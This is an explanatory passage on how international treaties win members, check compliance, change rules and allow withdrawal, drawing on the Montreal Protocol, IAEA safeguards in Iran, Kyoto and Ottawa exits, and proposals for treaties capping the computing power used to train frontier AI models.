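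| May 1993 | Parties stop importing listed products, including refrigerators and car air conditioners |
| September 2009 | The last remaining member of the United Nations joins |

The trade rules exempted any non-party that reported its data and that the parties judged to be in full compliance with the protocol's limits. A government that disliked the treaty could therefore keep its trade without joining if it cut its CFC use, which suited negotiators who cared more about reducing CFCs than about adding parties. According to Brack, who studied the trade measures, negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose was to maximise participation or to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the protocol.

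The parties never adopted the last planned ban, which would have covered goods such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The solvent evaporates, so customs officers cannot tell whether a board was cleaned with CFCs, and in 1993 the parties decided that the ban was not feasible. The measures that did take effect covered things that inspectors could identify at a border.

### The grace period and the fund

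UNEP's *Article 5* gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person an extra ten years to comply, as long as they stayed below that level. Americans were using more than 1 kg each. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so the limit would have let them use up to 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the whole world used in 1986. Neither country was near its limit, but both were planning to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes.

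The grace period did not persuade either of them to join. Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives. Article 5 committed the parties to "facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits, but did not specify an amount or an institution to provide them.

The London meeting of June 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of giving up the chemicals, such as that of converting a refrigerator factory. A committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries runs it. The Bush administration had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. The donors budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did within two years. The fund has since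 approved more than $4 billion in projects.

### Barrett's argument about growing membership

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits Montreal's success to credible sanctions and well-designed compliance mechanisms. In earlier work, he argued that the trade bans put more pressure on outsiders as more states join. A ban by most of the world's economies cuts an outsider off from most of its customers and suppliers, while a ban by two small countries barely affects its trade.

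In an example with invented numbers, ten states trade with each other, and each is 3 better off if it avoids the cuts, as in the ten-state game. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner makes a state 0.8 worse off. A state loses its trade with the members if it stays out, and with the remaining outsiders if it joins.

| Other states already in | Trade lost by staying out | Trade lost by joining | Net gain from joining |
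|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 | −10.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −5.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

A state prefers to stay out until seven others have joined, after which it and every remaining state prefer to join. The same ban can therefore leave a treaty with no members or with all ten, depending on how many join at the start. If the treaty takes effect only after eight ratifications, no state bears the losses of an early member, and once eight are in, none of them wants to leave. Montreal's double threshold worked similarly by delaying the bans until states making up most of the market had joined. But if two of the eight left, each of the other six would also do better outside.

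A ban also has to be credible, because refusing to trade hurts members too. Barrett argues that Montreal's members had their own reasons to enforce the ban. If they had cut production at home but kept buying CFCs from abroad, factories outside the protocol would have replaced the lost production, and members would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. Their chemical companies also wanted protection from cheaper foreign CFCs.

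### Did the bans bring states in?

Some of the record fits this account well. According to Gilligan, the founding members accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption, so outsiders stood to lose most of the market from the first year. South Korea is probably the best example. It was a large exporter of cars, refrigerators and electronics, and it joined in 1992, before the ban on products took effect, though it never drew money from the fund.

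China and India are harder to explain. China joined a year after the parties created the fund and 18 months before the export ban, and India joined six months before that ban, so each government knew about both the money and the threat when it decided. Both had publicly demanded money, and their large domestic markets made them less dependent on selling refrigerators abroad. But both would have needed to import some chemicals and equipment, or build more factories with technology that members were supposed to discourage their companies from selling. I doubt anyone can divide the credit between the fund and the bans with much confidence.

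The protocol's later amendments offer another test. The parties adopted four in the 1990s, three of which added new chemicals. Each needed separate ratification, so a state could have kept its old obligations and declined the new ones. But under Article 4, paragraph 9, in UNEP's current published version, a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the protocol. By the end of 2014 every party had ratified all four amendments. The Stockholm Convention's record is much weaker, with members accepting some additions and ignoring others. Money explains part of the difference, because the protocol's fund also covered the new chemicals.

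In 2016 the parties adopted another amendment at Kigali, on hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Its trade ban starts in 2033. American manufacturers lobbied for the amendment, partly because they feared losing export markets once the ban began, and the United States Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. But Congress had already ordered almost the same cuts in a 2020 law, so the ban seems to have helped persuade a state that had to do very little more to comply.

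### Three advantages that Montreal had

The United States had reason to act even if nobody else did. It had banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, as the OECD notes, seven years before the ozone convention. When the Environmental Protection Agency analysed the protocol, it compared the benefits and costs to the United States with and without other countries' participation, in billions of 1985 dollars:

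| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the estimated benefits came from preventing skin-cancer deaths through 2165. Estimates this long-term depend heavily on how the analyst values a life and discounts the future. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of sixty, they would still have exceeded the costs.

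This makes Montreal weaker evidence that trade bans can make a leading power restrain itself, since the United States needed no such pressure, but it doesn't weaken the case for using bans on other countries. By the agency's estimates, other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans, far more than the US contribution of about a quarter of a $240 million fund. If a protocol's leading states would each lose by acting alone, it has to attract its first members some other way and will have fewer willing donors.

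The second advantage was the availability of substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Cheap substitutes lower the cost of joining, so a smaller penalty or payment is enough. Their availability limits the treaty's value as a precedent less than it first appears to, because the treaty helped to produce them. Companies had put much of their research on substitutes aside in the early 1980s, when new rules on CFCs seemed unlikely, and resumed it when they expected limits. The precedent applies best where researchers already have a fair idea of what the replacement will be.

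About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore measure production by asking a few firms, and a country outside the protocol could not easily find another supplier. This concentration matters more for the trade bans than for the fund, because restrictions on a product that thousands of firms can make would be much harder to enforce. Even with CFCs, smuggling was profitable in the 1990s once legal supplies became expensive.

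### Do demanding treaties lose members?

Drafters might be tempted to ask less of states instead of giving them incentives to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that governments had long been doing this, because states choose which treaties to write and can choose ones that are easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The paper was a reply to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaty obligations even without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

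They measured difficulty by depth, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated the link to enforcement with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more in the short run by cheating. The threat that the other country will respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts require longer punishment, and even a threat to punish forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

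Downs and colleagues also counted Montreal among the shallow agreements. They noted that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and cited two analyses suggesting that the protocol had added little to what countries would have done anyway. One was by Barrett, who later emphasized the protocol's sanctions. The charge looks largely right for the United States in the early years, although companies may have cut emissions early because they expected a treaty. It looks wrong for developing countries, but most of the evidence came after Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996. By 2010 China and India had given up almost all use of CFCs, at a stage of growth when rising demand for refrigerators would otherwise have increased it. Downs and colleagues also conceded that some arms treaties of the late Cold War were deep despite having little enforcement, though they doubted that those reductions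 should count, since the Soviet Union had since collapsed.

Adding members makes a treaty shallower if they all have to follow the same rule. In Gilligan's example, eleven states, ranked from most to least keen to cut pollution, vote on a single limit. If all eleven join, the sixth state casts the deciding vote. If only the five keenest join, the third does, and the limit is much stricter.

He then let each state have its own limit. In his numerical example, without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

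| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the next three states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

When the reluctant state joins, most of the others cut more because they now get something in return. The Oslo sulphur protocol and the Montreal Protocol's grace period both worked roughly this way. Under the Oslo protocol, Germany cut by 83% and Greece not at all.

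Gilligan acknowledges that in his model nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts, so refusing only prolongs the talks. An opt-in protocol can go ahead without the fifth state, and the fifth state would prefer that. Its score in the model, where closer to zero is better, is −0.55 outside the treaty and −0.74 inside. The other four gain between 2.4 and 2.6 each if it joins. If gains could be transferred, any one of them could make up the fifth state's loss of 0.19 with less than a tenth of its own gain. Allowing different obligations thus removes the conflict between breadth and depth, but the reluctant state still needs a payment or a penalty before it will join.

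### What 211 treaties suggest

Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text had certain features, then compared how many ratifications the agreements had received by 2006, controlling for subject and how long each had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
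|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, within the range of chance |
| Enforcement | +6%, within the range of chance |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Assistance available to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Numerical targets seem to deter states from joining a treaty, but monitoring and enforcement do not. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, also notes that the few comparisons across treaties have found little support for a trade-off between how much a treaty demands and how many states join.

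An increase of 648% means about seven and a half times as many ratifications, and adding an aid clause to an existing draft is unlikely to achieve that. Negotiators include aid when they want developing countries to join, which they do in treaties on problems that concern the whole world. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control for these differences between treaties. It is somewhat reassuring that the effect was strongest among the poorest countries, which aid should influence most.

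The result on enforcement is of limited use. The study recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and it acknowledges that most such clauses may have little force. A treaty with Montreal's trade bans and one with a mild rebuke for latecomers would count the same. The data also exclude treaties that negotiators abandoned because the terms were too tough, so the study probably understates how much demanding terms deter states. It also gives every ratification equal weight, whether by Palau or China. The safest reading is that aid widens membership and that the usual mild enforcement does not narrow it.

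### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed penalizing countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Climate change lacks the advantages Montreal had, because cutting carbon dioxide is expensive, nearly every industry emits it, and most countries gain less from their own cuts than they spend. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he blamed free riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol. Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. The tariff is meant to make countries join, and a flat rate spares officials from calculating the emissions behind every shipment.

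He tested the idea in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region joins if it does better inside, and a coalition is stable if no group of regions wants to change its membership. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff fell well short of full participation.

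The incentive is limited because a region will stay out once the required cuts cost more than the tariff it would pay on its exports to members. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, which favours the club. Nordhaus recognised this difficulty and wanted governments to change trade law to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation.

Existing trade law is a serious obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization generally have to charge each other the same tariffs and keep them below agreed maximums. There are exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. The United States used them to defend a ban on shrimp from fisheries that did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, and in 2001 they approved a revised version. The Montreal Protocol's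 ban on buying CFCs fits these exceptions fairly well, and no government has ever brought a formal complaint against it. A tariff imposed on shirts because the country that made them has no carbon price would be much harder to defend. Frankel (2009) warned that the climate and trade regimes could be heading for conflict over such measures.

Political resistance may be a bigger problem than the law. Poorer countries see such penalties as a way for rich ones to impose their priorities, especially where the rich countries did most of the polluting. Large countries outside the group can also resist. In 2012 the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to pay, the United States passed a law that could bar American airlines from paying, and the EU suspended the charge for those flights within a year. The EU has since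 had more success with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods, which took effect in January 2026 despite objections from India and a WTO complaint from Russia. This charge depends on how a product was made and on any carbon price its maker has already paid, so joining a treaty would not by itself remove it. The G7's Climate Club, launched in 2022, takes its name from Nordhaus's proposal but has no tariff.

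Powerful states can also penalise countries for joining. In October 2025 governments were due to adopt a carbon charge on international shipping. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Barrett's model favours whichever side controls more trade, and a small country that depends on the American market might reasonably have decided to wait.

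Barrett had doubts about extending Montreal's approach to the whole climate problem. In a 2008 article he warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a treaty like Kyoto might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases and industries, each with the best enforcement available for it. An agreement on aluminium, for instance, could restrict trade in aluminium, which few governments would regard as an attack on their whole economy. Under separate agreements, however, countries can no longer make their cuts wherever they are cheapest, and some sectors, such as home heating, have no traded product to restrict.

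## Checking compliance, updating the rules and leaving

A state that joins a protocol for funding or market access may later break its rules, and after ten years the rules may no longer fit the problem. Drafters therefore need clauses on checking compliance, changing the rules and leaving the protocol. Governments read these clauses closely before ratifying because they largely determine how much freedom a state gives up.

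### Inspections that each state accepts separately

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. These checks can catch a government that diverts declared uranium, but until the 1990s the IAEA hardly looked for uranium that a government had never declared.

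Iraq took advantage of this. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA could in theory have demanded a special inspection of those buildings, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden site.

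In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as a legal document that the agency negotiates with an individual state to give assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
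| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the design of facilities that hold it | Uranium mines, related research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make enrichment equipment, and ten-year plans |
| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Anywhere on a nuclear site and, to take environmental samples, places elsewhere that the IAEA names |
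| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |

The protocol also protects the state under inspection. The IAEA may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. If the state cannot let inspectors into a place the IAEA has named, it must try to answer their questions some other way.

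Each Additional Protocol is a treaty between one state and the IAEA, so it needs no minimum number of ratifications. Australia's took effect in December 1997 and Iraq's in 2012, according to the IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The United States signed in June 1998 and did not bring its protocol into force until January 2009, but other states did not have to wait for it.

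By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and another 47 had only a safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted, bringing the total to at least 146. Many of these states, including Palau, Monaco and the Holy See, have very little to inspect.

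The IAEA's list of protocols for the end of 2024 does not include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria or Venezuela. Iran appears on it as having signed a protocol but never brought it into force. Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea says it has left. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers all have protocols, but these do not open their weapons programmes to inspection.

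States on this list may have reasons for refusing other than hiding something. Brazil, which is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and guards the design of its enrichment machines, has long argued that the nuclear powers should disarm before others accept more inspections. Brazil also opposes turning a voluntary measure into a standard for everyone, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, wants every state to join but agrees that joining is voluntary. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of bad intentions, which is a drawback of making inspections optional.

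In return for joining a protocol, a state can qualify for fewer routine IAEA inspections. The agency can reduce them once it concludes that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and it draws this conclusion only for states with a protocol in force. According to the European Union, the IAEA has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others.

#### Making the protocol a condition of supply

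Exporters of nuclear technology have tried to offer a bigger reward. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, by the following year, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, where the main exporters agree common rules, works by consensus, and its members include Brazil and Argentina. In 2011 the group adopted a narrower rule, covering only technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel. A buyer must have an Additional Protocol in force or, for the time being, take part in a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA has approved, as Brazil and Argentina already did through ABACC.

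Individual suppliers have gone further. Australia sells uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have a protocol. The United States put a similar condition in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which brought its protocol into force in December 2010. Saudi Arabia has also wanted American reactors but has resisted the same terms for years. A buyer that dislikes such conditions can still look to other reactor exporters, such as Russia and China.

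### Iran's protocol, applied twice and never ratified

Iran's record shows how much a state can do under a protocol without ratifying it, and how quickly it can stop.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | Iran signs its Additional Protocol and begins to apply it provisionally |
| February 2006 | It stops, after the IAEA's board decides to report it to the UN Security Council |
| January 2016 | It resumes provisional application under the 2015 nuclear deal |
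| February 2021 | It stops again, almost three years after the United States left the deal |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
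| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and inspections stop completely |
| June 2026 | The IAEA inspects the Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| September 2026 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council |

Provisional application gave inspectors access that would have been much harder to get without the protocol. In 2020 they used the protocol to demand access to two places that Iran had never declared. Iran refused for months before giving way, and samples from both places contained traces of processed uranium. Iran's failure to explain traces at undeclared sites later led the board to find it in breach of its safeguards agreement (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

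But Iran could end the arrangement whenever it chose. The 2015 deal provided for Iran to ratify the protocol, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the extra access would then have outlasted the deal. Since February 2021 inspectors have had no access under the protocol to any site in Iran, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) concludes that the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities. Iran also stopped following a separate rule that requires states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA still does not know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

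Ratification might not have changed as much as this suggests. Iran ratified its ordinary safeguards agreement in 1974 and has no right to suspend it, yet it has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. It told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Understandably, a government that has just lost its enrichment plants to air strikes would not want to reveal where the surviving uranium is. The IAEA says the agreement allows no exception for such circumstances.

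Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had lost continuity of knowledge of this material. In September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, but The Straits Times expected little to follow because Russia and China can veto action in the Security Council. In its report of 13 November the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

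Weak checks let a state cheat next door to the building that inspectors visit, as Iraq did. If drafters propose strong checks, states may reject them and leave the treaty with none, as happened when the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. An optional inspection protocol avoids that outcome, but it lets the states that others most want to inspect stay out. Drafters can therefore put basic checks in the same protocol as the limits, so that no state can accept one without the other, and make only the most intrusive inspections optional.

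### Changing a limit without another ratification

The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for changing its rules. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers by adopting an adjustment, which binds every party six months after official notice of the decision. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. They have always reached consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably helps. At London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 the parties both adjusted and amended the protocol, which allows a fair comparison of the two procedures.

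| Meeting | Adjustment | In force for every party | Amendment | In force for the first ratifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 instead of halving it | March 1991 | Adds more chemicals, including the solvent methyl chloroform | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Bring the end of CFC use forward to 1996 | September 1993 | Adds more chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide | June 1994 |

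The dates for ending CFC use apply to developed countries. The adjustments bound every party in less than a year. The amendments took between a year and a half and just over two years to take effect, even for the parties that had ratified them, and the last parties ratified much later. If each stricter CFC deadline had needed separate ratification, some parties could still have lawfully used half their old amount in the late 1990s.

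The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the protocol had never covered because they do not damage the ozone layer. It required twenty ratifications and took effect in January 2019. Most developed countries must cut their HFC use by 85% by 2036, while developing countries have until the mid-2040s to make cuts of 80% or 85%. More than 160 parties have accepted the amendment, including China and India, which both joined in 2021. Once a state has accepted it, the other parties can tighten that state's HFC schedule through adjustments, which the state does not have to ratify.

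Governments might well hesitate to give other countries this much power over them. The Montreal procedure covers only chemicals that a state has already agreed to limit, and neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group. Even so, it can raise problems under national law. In 2006 an American appeals court held that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions about how much methyl bromide farmers could still use, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. Those decisions were exemptions from the limits, not adjustments, but a legislature with similar doubts may refuse to ratify a protocol with a broad power of adjustment, or may insist on voting on each change.

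### The amendment that took effect on its last day

Kyoto's emission targets ran only from 2008 to 2012. At Doha in December 2012, the parties adopted an amendment that set new targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192, and reached that number in October 2020, when Jamaica and Nigeria accepted it. After the required 90 days, it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered.

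Fewer than forty countries had targets under the amendment, so most of the 144 acceptances had to come from governments with no new duty to cut emissions. Few of them opposed it, but they had little reason to hurry, and a parliament with a full timetable can leave such a bill for years. The European Union, which accounted for most of the emissions covered, was also slow and did not formally accept the amendment until December 2017. Japan and Russia had refused new targets altogether.

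The delay probably made little difference to emissions. The EU put its target into its own law and cut by more than it had promised. The Doha conference had also invited the parties to apply the amendment provisionally, but no state had to. If a government had abandoned its target in 2016, the others could not have accused it of breaking a binding limit. A better rule might have counted only acceptances from the states taking on targets, or made each state's target binding as soon as that state accepted the amendment.

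### Parties bound by different versions

Suppose that in 2036 the parties to the invented air pollution protocol adopt an amendment that halves the emissions cap, and that the default rules of the 1969 Convention apply. A, B and H accept the amendment, but C, D and E do not. F, which had announced in 2033 that it would stay out, then joins the protocol. Unless F says otherwise, A, B and H can hold it to the lower cap, but C, D and E can hold it only to the old cap, and it can hold them only to the old cap too.

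Each amendment that states can accept or refuse independently doubles the number of possible sets of obligations, so five amendments allow 32. The Montreal Protocol's drafters reduced this to six by letting a state ratify an amendment only if it has also ratified the earlier ones. Bélanger and Morin counted 20 chemicals added to the Stockholm Convention, and independent choices on each would allow more than a million combinations.

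When states have accepted different versions of an environmental treaty, the problem is mostly an inconvenience for lawyers and customs officers, since each state can keep cutting its own pollution whatever its neighbours have accepted. The problem is more serious when states accept limits only because their rivals do. A state may then prefer to wait rather than accept a stricter limit while its rival keeps the old one. Drafters can prevent an amendment from taking effect until named states have accepted it, though this brings back the risk of a veto.

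### Notice periods and grounds for leaving

A government that dislikes a new rule or regrets accepting an old one may want to leave the treaty. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after failing for years to persuade it to lift its moratorium on commercial whaling. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the 1969 Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Most drafters therefore include a withdrawal clause.

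| Treaty | Minimum stay | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 | Two years | None, but one state's notice ended the treaty for all |
| NPT, 1968 | None | Three months | "Extraordinary events" that threaten the state's "supreme interests" |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | None | Six months | The same |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Four years | One year | None |
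| Kyoto Protocol, 1997, and Paris Agreement, 2015 | Three years | One year | None |
| Ottawa mine treaty, 1997 | None | Six months | The state must explain its reasons, and cannot leave during a war |

A withdrawal condition such as "extraordinary events" obliges a government to justify leaving in public, but the government itself decides whether such events have occurred. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

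A minimum stay can limit the effect of one government's decision to leave a treaty. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's three-year minimum stay and one-year notice period delayed the exit until November 2020, and the country rejoined under his successor within four months. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the minimum stay had ended, so the exit took only the one-year notice period.

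#### Canada leaves Kyoto before the bill arrives

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emission allowances, and the government gave notice of withdrawal that week. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended.

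Canada broke no rule by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. The target covered total emissions over five years, so no state could have missed it before the end of 2012. Under the protocol's compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but Canada had left by then. If a protocol's notice period is shorter than the period over which it measures compliance, a state can ignore the limit and leave before anyone can hold it responsible. Drafters can prevent this by setting annual limits or by requiring a departing state to make up any shortfall from its years as a party.

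#### Five countries leave the mine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa treaty, and had left by the end of December. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they could not deny themselves mines while Russia was using them in Ukraine. The treaty's supporters replied that the ban was meant for exactly the times when armies are tempted to use mines, and that mines would go on killing civilians after any war.

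Ukraine was also a party, but because it was at war its withdrawal could not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected. In 2023 Russia had similarly suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

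The rule against leaving during a war was meant to keep the ban in place when it mattered most. But it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts, as the Baltic states, Finland and Poland did. It also did not stop Ukraine, which considered its survival at stake, from setting the ban aside. A strict exit clause can turn what would have been a lawful withdrawal into an open breach, and a government that foresees this may decide not to ratify.

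#### How an agreement to limit AI might end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how states might relax or leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, that some weaker states have not, and that the members cannot switch off each other's computers. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed states the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before then. (He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three.)

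Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on one scenario. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but a company had completed one frontier facility in about four, so he chose four. He compared this with notice periods in 86 international agreements, using data that Koremenos and Nau published in 2010. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require longer notice.

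The comparison shows that four months would be short but not unusual. It cannot show whether four months is right for AI. In the scenario, a member can begin its own larger training run as the outsider's data centre opens only if it gives notice on the day construction starts. If the members take two months to discover the construction, the outsider gets a two-month start. Finke acknowledges that faster construction or reliable monitoring of outsiders' computing power would change the calculation.

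The scenario also does not cover a member that wants to leave to get ahead. A cap on training runs does not stop anyone from building data centres, so that member could prepare everything first, give notice, and begin training four months later. The other members would want much longer to respond. The treaty could handle both cases by borrowing the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. If members could quickly vote to raise the cap for everyone when an outsider came close, they could require a year's notice from a single state that wanted to leave.

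Under Finke's full proposal, the agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The time limit makes joining less daunting for a government that fears giving up the technology forever. But if an extension requires every member's agreement, a single state could end the limits by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the move to the next phase, and the same rule could apply to an extension. Governments would then have to decide at the start which states belong to that group.

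## The AI convention that exists and the AI protocols that have been proposed

States have written one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention contains no limit on computing power like the one Finke studied, and it was still not in force in late 2026. Protocols on frontier AI exist only as proposals.

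### What the convention asks of its parties

The signed text (Council of Europe, 2024) states most duties as measures that each party "shall adopt or maintain". These measures must keep AI consistent with human rights law and seek to prevent its use to undermine courts or elections. They must also provide adequate transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and make someone accountable for harm. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025), a commentary by a lawyer who helped draft the convention, lists further duties. Governments must assess risks, give victims legal remedies and ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

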